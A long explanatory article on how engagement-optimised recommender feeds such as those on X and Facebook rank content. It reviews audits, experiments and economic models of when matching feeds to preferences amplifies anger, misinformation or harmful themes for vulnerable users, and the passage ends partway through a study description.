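# Harms of engagement-optimised recommendation: which content gets worse when feeds match preferences

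## What is a feed optimised for engagement?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next clip on a video service. The main feeds of the large platforms order items largely by predicted engagement. Engagement means recorded behaviour, such as watching, clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and coming back the next day. A feed optimised for engagement starts with whatever the software predicts that particular user will respond to most strongly.

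Platforms that depend on advertising optimise for engagement because they need large audiences. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Feeds* that these companies reward their product teams for short-term gains in usage.

Critics blame these feeds for self-harm, eating disorders, compulsive use, false health beliefs and political extremism. They usually combine three claims that need separate evidence: that a feed shows more of some kind of content, that it shows that content to particular people, and that seeing it harms them. A feed could show everyone twice as many cooking videos without harming anyone. It could also redirect most dieting content to users with eating disorders without changing the total amount on the platform.

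### One request, from start to finish

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its default feed, "For You", which gives outsiders an unusually clear view of how it works. X (2026) described the feed's stages in documentation updated in May, and a much larger release in August added the numbers used in ranking.

When a user opens the feed, the software fetches their recent likes, replies and shares, along with the accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate items, which are posts that might interest them. Some come from followed accounts. Others come from a search across the whole platform, in which one neural network condenses the user's history into a string of numbers, a second network does the same for each post, and the software picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Preference matching, which means choosing items that resemble what this user or similar users responded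 to before, therefore starts before the candidates are ranked.

Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts they have blocked. The rest goes to the ranking model, a transformer (the type of neural network also used in chatbots). For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, open it, linger on it, follow its author and so on. The May documentation lists fifteen such actions, four of them negative: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The software combines the probabilities into one score per post, sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned, AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, reports that a few thousand candidates go in, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen. The extra 15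 are there to replace any posts that a final safety check removes.

The model scores each post in isolation. A tenth post on one theme gets the same score as it would alone, so any variety has to come from later corrections. X applies several of these. The second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, with a minimum of 25% for later posts. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. A final step gives up some predicted engagement to make the selected posts less alike. The author rule restrains a single prolific account, but only the final step affects a theme that hundreds of accounts post about.

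The platform then records the user's response, even if they just scroll past. This record becomes part of the history used for the user's next request, and engineers also use such records to retrain the model. Since users can respond only to what the feed showed them, the data used to train the next version depend partly on what the previous version recommended.

Platforms rely on different behaviours. TikTok's feed relies heavily on implicit signals such as how long a user watches a video, alongside likes and follows, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs as they think* (2026). A user can therefore change what the feed shows without liking or following anything.

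### The score

The step that combines the predictions is a weighted sum:

Score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item and a runs over the possible actions. P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that the user takes action a on item i, and wₐ is the weight the platform gives that action. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, while people at the company set the weights.

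Antipov's (2026) Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link in X's August release. A separate rule in the same code raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for an original post when its author and the user follow each other.

A made-up example shows how much one weight can matter. Suppose a user has two such friends, one who has posted a holiday photo and one who has posted a complaint about a neighbour's parking. The model predicts that the user is much more likely to like the photo and somewhat more likely to reply to the complaint. For simplicity, only likes and replies count.

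| | Holiday photo | Parking complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 30% | 6% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Score with reply weight 5 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18 |
| Score with reply weight 20 | 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 | 0.03 + 0.60 = 0.63 |

The photo comes first with a reply weight of 5, but the complaint overtakes it once the weight passes 6 and leads by a wide margin at 20. The user's tastes and the predictions stay the same throughout, and only the company's choice of how much replies count has changed. Engagement can mislead because the things people reply to may not be the things that do them good.

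The negative weights are large: −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report, compared with 0.5 for a like. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has collected. Soon after the August release, people began to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X's engineers added a note the next day to correct this. Antipov explains that the predicted chance of a report is, on average, more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. At exactly a thousand to one, the report term would subtract a little under half of what the like term adds. Part of a weight's size therefore corrects for how rare the action is, so the weights alone don't show how much X values each action.

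Platforms also tend to change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of an earlier release. In October 2026, Elon Musk announced two changes meant to make X's ranking depend less on familiar signals such as likes, reposts and replies, as Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported. By early December, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a marketer's AI-assisted reading of the newest code. Relative to a like, the penalty for "not interested" shrank from about 86 times the weight to about 79 times. The ratios matter because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order of posts unchanged.

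The same update covers posts that push readers to reply, share or click. X's software labels these posts, and the company says that when a post is labelled for replies, its predicted replies add nothing to its score. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in use, because the public code leaves out the last switch that controls it.

Published code often leaves gaps like this. Outsiders cannot check that X's servers run exactly the code the company posts. In 2026 X also removed most of the hand-written rules, leaving the trained model to determine relevance. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, called the January release less transparent than one might assume; earlier versions had openly revealed a preference for Musk's own posts. Unlike a written rule, a tendency that a model has learned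 from billions of past reactions shows only in what the feed serves, which is why so much of the evidence on harm comes from watching feeds from outside.

### Amplification and preference matching

Amplification and preference matching are two effects of such a system that are easy to confuse. Amplification means showing an item or a kind of content more than a stated baseline feed would. Pure amplification shows that content more to every user, while preference matching shows it more to some users and less to others.

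Suppose dieting videos make up 10% of the baseline feed of each of a hundred users. A new ranking that raises this share to 20% for everyone amplifies dieting videos twofold. Another ranking that gives ten users 55% and the other ninety 5% leaves the average at 10%. A researcher who measured only the average would correctly report no amplification, even though ten people now have feeds made up mostly of dieting videos. If those ten are the people whom such videos hurt most, the second ranking could easily do more damage than the first.

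The same formula produces both amplification and matching. When nearly everyone is more likely to respond to a certain kind of post, its probabilities are high and the ranking amplifies it for most users. Raising the weight on an action also amplifies posts that provoke that action. Matching comes from differences between users' probabilities for the same post. Real feeds do both at once, but the remedies differ, since changing the weights can reduce amplification while leaving matching largely intact.

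The distinction also affects what evidence a claim needs. An average over many users can support the claim that a platform amplifies certain material, but showing that the platform sends that material to vulnerable people requires data on who received what.

### More than what?

Any claim that a feed amplifies content depends on the baseline it is compared with. The usual baseline is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Other possible baselines are a random sample of all user uploads, a feed of the most popular posts overall, or the same platform's feed before a ranking change.

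The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether a recommender increases exposure to a topic. For example, a user might follow so many fitness accounts that 20% of their chronological feed is about dieting, while dieting makes up 2% of uploads across the platform. If 10% of their ranked feed is about dieting, the recommender has halved their exposure relative to the chronological feed but multiplied it by five relative to a random sample of uploads. The chronological feed reflects the user's own choice of accounts, which earlier recommendations may have shaped, while the sample of uploads is not personalised.

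The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either. It favours whoever posts most often, and Moehring and colleagues warn that it naturally rewards spam-like behaviour. It also leaves out all posts from accounts the user does not follow, so switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one changes the pool of posts as well as their order, and either change could explain a difference between the two feeds. Services where users do not follow accounts have no such baseline.

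X has a second tab, "Following", which many people assume is chronological. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, reports that X began sorting that tab by predicted engagement in November 2025, although Musk said that users could still get the unfiltered order. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but if the report is right, anyone who uses the tab as a baseline without checking the setting may be comparing two ranked feeds.

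### How researchers test a feed

An audit tests from outside what a recommender serves. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run accounts that imitate users with set interests, such as a 13-year-old who lingers on videos about weight loss, and count what the feed sends them. The researchers control everything each account does, so they can trace a change in its feed to a change in its behaviour. But a scripted account may watch more single-mindedly than any person would, and it can't show how the feed affects a person's mood.

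In a data donation, real users give researchers the record of what a platform showed them. Researchers can then study what people actually see, including which users see the most content on a theme. They cannot easily separate what the recommender pushed from what the user sought out, and people who volunteer their data may differ from those who do not.

The claim that a feed harms people is causal, and the strongest test of it is a field experiment, which randomly assigns real users to different feeds and compares outcomes such as mood, beliefs or time spent. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in their feed. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues compared X's "For You" ranking with a chronological feed in an experiment with nearly 5,000 users (summarised in Nature Asia's *Social sciences*, 2026). Such a trial changes only the participants' feeds. Their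 friends still see ranked posts, and creators still make posts that rank well, so the trial can miss effects that depend on everyone's feed changing at once.

Experiments often report their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation lets readers compare studies that used different questionnaires. For example, on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations shifts the group's average by 2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the original distribution to about the 54th percentile. An effect of 0.5 would move them to about the 69th.

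By that measure, 0.1 is small for any one person, but it can still matter in a large population, especially for the number of people with extreme scores. If 5% of users score badly enough to count as depressed and everyone's score worsens by 0.1 standard deviations, the share rises to about 6.1%, roughly a fifth more cases.

The average also doesn't show how an effect is distributed. A mean loss of 2 points could come from every user losing 2 points, or from one user in twenty losing 40 while the rest are unaffected. Because the feed matches content to individuals, it could well produce the second pattern. To distinguish the two, a study has to include enough of the people most at risk to measure the effect on them, and report their results as well as those for the whole sample.

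## Why would ranking by engagement favour harmful content?

Platforms rank by engagement largely because they can measure it. A company that sells advertising wants people to enjoy its feed and come back, but that aim is too vague to determine which post a user should see first. The 2025 review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that around 42 million daily users of X write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred. To rank these posts, engineers have to turn "a good experience" into a number for each one, and the numbers they have are clicks, likes and watch time.

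Ranking by engagement assumes that people's behaviour shows what they want. Wants inferred from behaviour are called revealed preferences, and wants that people report when asked are called stated preferences. If the two always agreed, ranking by engagement would give users what they value. Even where they disagree, the errors could be fairly harmless, since random errors would mostly show users content that bores them. Engagement ranking favours harmful content only if people respond strongly to things they don't value and those things tend to be harmful.

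### When impulse and judgement disagree

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of the first condition. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps and wants more, or is hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach.

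The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's judgement as the user's welfare. The user goes through a feed one item at a time. Four quantities describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
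- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive self. When that happens, the user moves on to the next item whatever the reflective self would prefer. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the reflective self is finished but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Adding the phases gives:

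Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If expected welfare would be negative, the reflective self sees this coming and stays away, so both figures drop to zero.

Suppose an item is worth 3, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 0.8. The table shows what happens as the platform picks increasingly tempting content and nothing else changes.

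| Moreishness (p) | Items the user wanted | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A company that tested these versions against each other would see sessions nearly triple between the first row and the fourth, and would adopt the fourth, even though the user's welfare would be 90% lower. Sessions peak at 15 items, when p is about 0.91 and welfare is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. If moreishness rises slightly further, the user quits, which fits the familiar case of a very heavy user who suddenly deletes their account.

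The company can't tell from session length alone that welfare is low. A 14-item session could also come from content that tempts nobody (p = 0) but holds the reflective self's interest for longer (q of about 0.93). Welfare would then be 28 instead of 1.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because tempting items can also be better ones. If the value of an item rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, welfare climbs from 10 to a peak of about 11.5, with sessions of around six items, then falls to zero with sessions of nearly 20. In this case, a company that keeps increasing engagement helps its users at first but then goes past the point where their welfare is highest.

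The most engaging content can fall short of the best for the user because it is more moreish, or because it holds their interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a decent guide to what is best for the user when little of the content is moreish and most items are about equally valuable.

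Although the platform in the model tries to maximise welfare, it fails because it can observe only session length. But the only harm in the model is wasted time. The extra items in the table give the reflective self nothing, but they don't leave the user with a false belief about a vaccine or a worse view of their own body. The model therefore explains overuse better than it explains harm from particular themes. To explain that harm, we need to know what sort of content ranks highest when a platform ranks by engagement.

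### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents were substantially more likely to be shared than other posts, an effect much stronger than that of emotional language. Findings like this suggest what a ranking trained on shares might favour, but they don't account for users' own choices. People may follow hostile accounts because they like them, in which case hostile posts would get many shares under any ranking.

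Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, designed an audit to separate the two. They preregistered it by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter (now X) at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid the page so that nobody read them early. The researchers also collected the top ten from the person's chronological feed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, what emotions its author expressed, how it made the person feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked about partisanship and hostility.

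Because each participant judged both sets, differences between participants could not explain the results. The table gives the main ones in standard deviations.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
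| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers want to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Readers want to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets selected by the ranking, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%. These are clear increases, though anger was already common in the chronological feed.

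The last two rows are the most direct evidence on whether engagement tracks value. Across all topics, people slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose, so engagement does carry some information about what they want. On politics, they preferred the chronological tweets. Yet Milli and colleagues point out that Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed. At least for political content, the ranking followed people's behaviour when it conflicted with their stated preferences.

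The audit has limits. Participants rated each tweet straight after reading it, so a lower opinion of the other side may have faded within the hour. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. 53% were under 35, compared with 33% in the survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Earlier rankings may also have shaped the chronological baseline, so the audit could miss long-run effects.

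#### What changed when users chose

Milli's team then built a feed for each person from their stated preferences. Of the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten with the highest scores, counting "yes, I want to see this" as 1, indifference as 0 and "no" as −1. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

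The stated-preference feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side. Twitter's ranking had shown people somewhat more from their political opponents than the chronological feed did (16% of political tweets, up from 11%), and ranking by stated preference removed much of this. Nearly all the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the stated-preference feed and Twitter's ranking in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

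So ranking tweets by what people said they wanted reduced the anger they saw, but also made their feeds somewhat more like-minded. It is hard to judge how large that second effect would be in practice, because the study could choose from only 20 tweets per person, about half of them already selected for engagement. A platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side. Later tests of alternative rankings have more posts to choose from.

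#### Replies, likes and values

A newer study of X suggests which kind of engagement may be responsible. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label each post for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and compared these with the values the users said they held.

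The values expressed in posts from accounts people followed correlated moderately with their own, at 0.30 on average. But the values that the ranking amplified among those posts correlated negatively with the users' own, at −0.15. The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. The ranking favoured posts expressing conformity, security and tradition over posts expressing care or concern for others.

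The posts people liked and reposted matched their values well. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. That makes sense if people often reply in order to argue. X's ranking gives replies far more weight than likes, up to 27 times as much in the code published in 2023. A user who keeps arguing with posts they dislike could therefore end up seeing more of them.

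This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and only about 65 of those acts (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues also say that the mechanism still needs to be tested causally. A mismatch in values isn't necessarily harmful either, since a person who cares about tradition could benefit from reading someone who doesn't.

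### Facebook's 2018 change

A second mechanism comes from differences between users rather than a conflict within each one. Some people engage far more than others, and the ranking counts every action, so the most active users have more influence over it. This would happen even if everybody engaged only with posts they sincerely valued.

In January 2018 Facebook moved its News Feed ranking away from passive signals such as clicks and towards shares, reactions and comments, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, said that news people shared and talked about would get a boost, while news they only read would reach fewer people. Internal documents disclosed in 2021 describe a score that raised a post if the user was likely to reshare it and if friends were then likely to react, comment and pass it on.

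*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, *Journal of Public Economics*, February 2026) models this change. In the model, readers want to know the truth about some question, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each reader starts with a private estimate. The estimates form a bell curve around the truth, and so do the positions of the available news items.

Before clicking, a reader can see only which side an item takes. Most readers prefer items from their own side, and all of them are more likely to click on items near the top. After clicking, they learn the item's exact viewpoint and may like or share it, but only if it is close to their own.

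The key assumption is that people with extreme views like and share more. In the simplest version of the formula, a reader at the exact centre never likes or shares anything. A reader one standard deviation from the centre has a 39% chance of being someone who does, and a reader two standard deviations out has an 86% chance. Items are ranked by popularity, which rises by 1 with each click and by a further amount, η (eta), with each like or share. The company chooses η.

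Suppose a moderate article has 1,000 clicks and 20 shares, while an extreme one has 600 clicks and 100 shares. If the ranking counts only clicks, the moderate article leads by 1,000 to 600. If each share adds as much as 10 clicks (η = 10), the extreme article leads by 1,600 to 1,200. Its higher position then brings in more clicks, some from moderate readers who would otherwise have read something else. Any extreme readers among the new ones also share it.

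In the published simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6 on the model's scale. The gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a company that maximises engagement would choose a high η. Germano and colleagues call this effect "crowding out the truth".

If moderates share as readily as extremists, a higher η *reduces* misinformation and polarisation, because most readers start near the truth and their shares lift accurate items. Among more than 10 million American Facebook users, sharing of political and world news clustered at the ideological extremes, while sharing of sport, entertainment and travel did not. By this logic, ranking by popularity should work well for restaurants but poorly for vaccines once they have become a partisan issue.

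The other variation ranks items separately for each side, based mainly on the behaviour of like-minded people. This personalisation raises engagement and polarisation but barely changes misinformation, because it mostly swaps one side's inaccurate items for the other's. The damage to accuracy here comes from amplification rather than from preference matching.

The model assumes that readers' opinions centre on the truth, so an extreme item is always less accurate. But on some questions the majority is wrong and a minority is right, and the paper acknowledges that its results may change when the truth lies far from the point that divides the two sides.

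#### How well do the surveys fit?

To test the model, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio compared people more and less exposed to Facebook, before and after the change in ranking. If the more exposed group's views shifted more, the new ranking might be the reason.

The Italian analysis used 26,558 interviews from June 2017 to June 2018. Among people who used the internet to form political opinions, the share who placed themselves outside the moderate centre rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to everyone else, from a base of 36% in the whole sample. The gap opened about three months after the change. Affective polarisation, meaning warmth towards one's own party and dislike of others, also rose. The article's text gives the increase as around 0.9 standard deviations, but its table shows a rise of 0.067 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.57, or about 0.12 standard deviations.

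In 11,234 US survey responses from 2016 to 2019, the share of people calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media, from a base of 19%. The size of the difference depended on the statistical controls.

Both results point in the direction the model predicts, but they match it only loosely. Neither survey measured misinformation, so half of the model's main claim went untested. The Italian survey had no question about Facebook, so general internet use served as a proxy. Anything else that affected internet users differently from non-users in early 2018 would produce the same pattern, and Italy held a general election that March. Leaving out January to March made the estimates slightly larger, if anything, which weakens the election explanation but can't rule out a lasting effect of the campaign.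 The American surveys came at irregular intervals, and one of the four estimates is too imprecise to be statistically significant at the usual level.

Experimental evidence also conflicts with this account. When researchers switched individual Facebook users to a different feed in 2020, the users' political attitudes did not measurably change. Germano and colleagues reply that such experiments miss the effects of changing everyone's feed at once. That could well be right, but their surveys can't separate this explanation from the others.

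### Would harmed users leave?

A platform that makes its users miserable should lose them. If it does, competition and self-interest should push it to correct a harmful ranking without outside pressure.

Interviewed by Rand and Hendrix (2025) for *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms*, Cornell University doctoral researcher Cristiana Firullo argued that platforms want happy users because happy users return and bring in money. "There is a misalignment, but I don't think it's deliberate," she said. She blames the use of engagement as a proxy for happiness. In her account, engagement doesn't show whether users are enjoying the content or obsessed with it, and obsessed users engage more. The feed then shows them more of the same, which deepens the obsession and increases their engagement further. She adds that each item may be harmless on its own and cause harm only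 in combination with others.

Some evidence from inside the industry supports her view that better measurement would benefit platforms. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding users' survey answers to a ranking can improve retention. But testing for retention doesn't seem to have protected Twitter's users from anger. Before the audit, Milli's team had predicted that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether users come back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

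In the model of the two selves, users leave only when a platform's total value to them falls below zero, which may explain why the threat of leaving does little to restrain platforms. In the earlier table, a user whose welfare has dropped from 10 to 1 still has a reason to stay. Even this limited restraint depends on users being able to foresee how a visit will go.

Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, drop that assumption. In their model, each platform chooses what share of its feed to fill with harmful content, defined as content that increases the time people spend but lowers their welfare. Rational users take the harm into account when they choose a platform. Naive users don't, either because they don't know about it or because they know but can't resist, and harmful content makes a platform more attractive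 to them.

A platform with no competitors has two sensible options. It can keep everyone by limiting harmful content to the most that rational users will tolerate, or it can show as much as possible and keep only naive users. Suppose revenue depends on total minutes, and users spend 40 minutes a day on the milder feed and 60 on the harmful one. The harmful feed then earns at least as much if two-thirds or more of users are naive, since two-thirds of 60 is 40. If users spent 80 minutes on it, half would be enough. Banchio and his co-authors cite evidence that up to 60% of social media users have self-control problems of this kind, which is between those two thresholds. The better option therefore depends on how much extra time harmful content produces, which the model doesn't specify.

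Competition doesn't necessarily reduce harmful content. When there are enough naive users, the dominant platform keeps them while showing the maximum amount of harmful content, and rational users move to the competitor. Because the dominant platform no longer competes for rational users, the competitor can raise its own harmful content until they are barely better off than if they used neither platform. The users who leave are the ones whose departure might have led the dominant platform to show less harmful content. Competition drives harmful content to zero only when naive users are few and neither platform has an advantage.

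Banchio and colleagues assume rather than show that harmful content is more engaging, and their platforms know exactly how much of it they serve, while Firullo's do not. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a company that keeps whichever version of its feed people use longest can end up with the harmful one without anyone deciding to cause harm.

A company can less easily plead ignorance once its staff have raised the problem. In 2018, a Facebook research team warned the company that its "algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Rathje and colleagues describe, and the company allegedly shut the research down. Facebook gave shares and comments more weight that same year.

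## When does narrowing a feed make its content more harmful?

A user's feed narrows when one theme takes up a growing share of it, and this often does no harm. Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023), in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, contrast two users. One gets increasingly specific taco recipes and is no worse off. The other is depressed, responds to posts about sadness and hopelessness, gets more of them, and may become more depressed. Both feeds are ranked the same way, so narrowing alone can't explain why only the second user is at risk.

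Four things can make a narrowed feed more harmful than a varied one:

- **Dose effect:** each item does more harm the more of that theme the person has already seen.
- **Vulnerability matching:** the theme goes mainly to the people it is most likely to hurt.
- **Displacement:** the theme pushes out content that would have corrected or relieved it.
- **Drift:** the items on the theme get stronger over time.

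Any one of these can be enough. Without them, narrowing moves harm from some users to others but doesn't raise the total.

### Dose

In a made-up example, ten people see 100 diet videos between them. Varied feeds show 10 to each person, while narrowed feeds show 82 to one person and 2 to each of the other nine. Whether narrowing increases total harm depends on how harm grows with the number of videos a person sees.

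| Harm to each person grows | Total with 10 videos each | Total with 82 for one, 2 for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| in proportion to views | 100 | 100 |
| with the square of views | 1,000 | 6,760 |
| with the square root of views | 31.6 | 21.8 |

The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the second row, a person's first video adds 1 unit of harm and their 82nd adds 163, which is why concentrating the videos is so damaging. In the third row, the 82nd video adds only about 0.06, and narrowing cuts total harm by nearly a third, but the heavy viewer still suffers almost three times as much harm as before.

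Content that people compare themselves to is plausibly more harmful the more of it they see. One video of a very thin stranger is easy to dismiss, but eighty can make that body type start to look like the norm. Shocking footage may become less harmful with repetition if viewers get used to it. Some content can be dangerous after a single viewing. *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design* (Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, 2026), a guide for judges, describes the "blackout challenge", a choking game that reports have linked to the deaths of several children. With content like that, the number of people who see it matters more than how often each person sees it.

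Research on repetition doesn't clearly support one row of the table. People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Secară and Opre (2026) review this research in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* and note that the first few repetitions raise belief the most, which is closer to the square root than the square. On political extremism, *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, the plan for a systematic review, reports that mere exposure to radical messages had little or no effect on people's attitudes in experiments. According to theories of radicalisation, the effect comes from repeated exposure, which an experiment that shows people a message or two can't test.

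### Vulnerability

Now suppose that harm is proportional to views, but the heavy viewer is five times as sensitive to diet videos as each of the other nine people. If everyone watches 10 videos, total harm is 9 × 10 + 5 × 10 = 140. If the heavy viewer watches 82 and the others watch 2 each, it is 5 × 82 + 9 × 2 = 428. Total harm roughly triples, even though each extra video does a given person the same amount of harm.

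The effect of narrowing depends on who the heavy viewer is. If a dietitian of ordinary sensitivity gets the 82 videos and the sensitive person sees only 2, total harm falls to 108. If the sensitive person gets most of the videos instead, vulnerability matching can outweigh the diminishing effect of each extra video. When harm grows with the square root of the number of videos seen, the total rises from 44.3 to 58.0, and it would rise for any heavy viewer more than about 2.7 times as sensitive as the rest.

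Media research offers a reason to expect such matching. Valkenburg and Peter (2013), in *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model*, tried to explain why thousands of studies had found effects that were small on average and sometimes contradictory. For example, two reviews had put the correlation between violent video games and aggression at 0.08 and 0.19. Valkenburg and Peter proposed that media affect some people much more than others, and described three kinds of susceptibility. Dispositional susceptibility includes personality, beliefs and mood. Developmental susceptibility comes from a person's stage of life, and social susceptibility from family, friends, school and culture. Each kind influences both what people choose to watch and how strongly they respond to it.

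Because of this double influence, matching content to people's preferences could also match it to their vulnerabilities. If low mood makes someone both linger on sad posts and take them harder, a recommender that responds to the lingering will show more sad posts to the people most at risk from them, without any diagnosis. *Sexually Explicit Internet Material and Adolescents' Sexual Uncertainty* draws a related prediction from the model, that media content reinforces a person's existing ways of thinking when it matches them. Recommending by preference selects for content that matches in this way.

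Strümke and her co-authors warn that a ranking model could form an internal pattern that stands for depression even though nobody designed it to, but they don't measure how often this happens. Researchers have detected signs of depression in people's posts and phone use, but the models they use often work poorly on new groups of people. A leaked Facebook document, which *The Australian* reported on in 2017, described models that identified users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure", and showed that Facebook was interested in helping advertisers reach them. The document suggests that a platform can infer these states, but it doesn't show that Facebook's feed acted on them.

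The effects seem to vary widely. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, found that social media use was associated with better momentary wellbeing in some teenagers, worse wellbeing in others, and little or no difference in the rest. These associations don't show that social media caused the differences. Susceptibility may also change over time. *Changing or stable?* (2024) gives a first estimate that stable factors explain about half of the variation in how social media affects adolescents' wellbeing and self-esteem. The other half reflects changing circumstances or imprecise measurement. If changing circumstances account for much of it, platforms couldn't protect vulnerable users by drawing up a fixed list of them.

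Researchers disagree about how much age matters. Valkenburg and Peter think that development influences media use and responses most strongly in childhood and early adulthood. Firullo, the Cornell researcher who blames the use of engagement as a proxy for happiness, told Rand and Hendrix that regulators focus too much on age. "I'm 27 and I'm vulnerable," she said. She thinks teenagers suffer more because they use social media more, whereas Valkenburg and Peter emphasise young people's sensitivity to media. If she is right, today's heavy users will still have the problem as adults, when protections that end at 18 no longer cover them. Neither explanation establishes whether real feeds disproportionately direct harmful content to vulnerable people, a question that researchers have studied for eating disorders.

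### Displacement

When Firullo had an eating disorder, she would open Instagram for entertainment and find videos about food and exercise crowding out everything else. She also describes a cancer patient who wants a break from the illness but keeps getting advertisements for cancer treatments because of their past searches. Those advertisements might be accurate and even useful, but the patient is harmed by losing the entertainment they displace, such as cat videos.

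When a feed narrows around false claims, it crowds out corrections. This matters much less when a theme needs no correction or relief, as with taco recipes, or when the user gets the missing material elsewhere.

Secară and Opre randomly assigned 228 people in Romania, mostly young women, to four groups that read one article a day for two weeks. One group read articles that praised dietary supplements, one read articles that criticised them, one read a mixture of both, and one read articles about space exploration. Participants rated how effective and how harmful supplements were, and said whether they would recommend them to a loved one.

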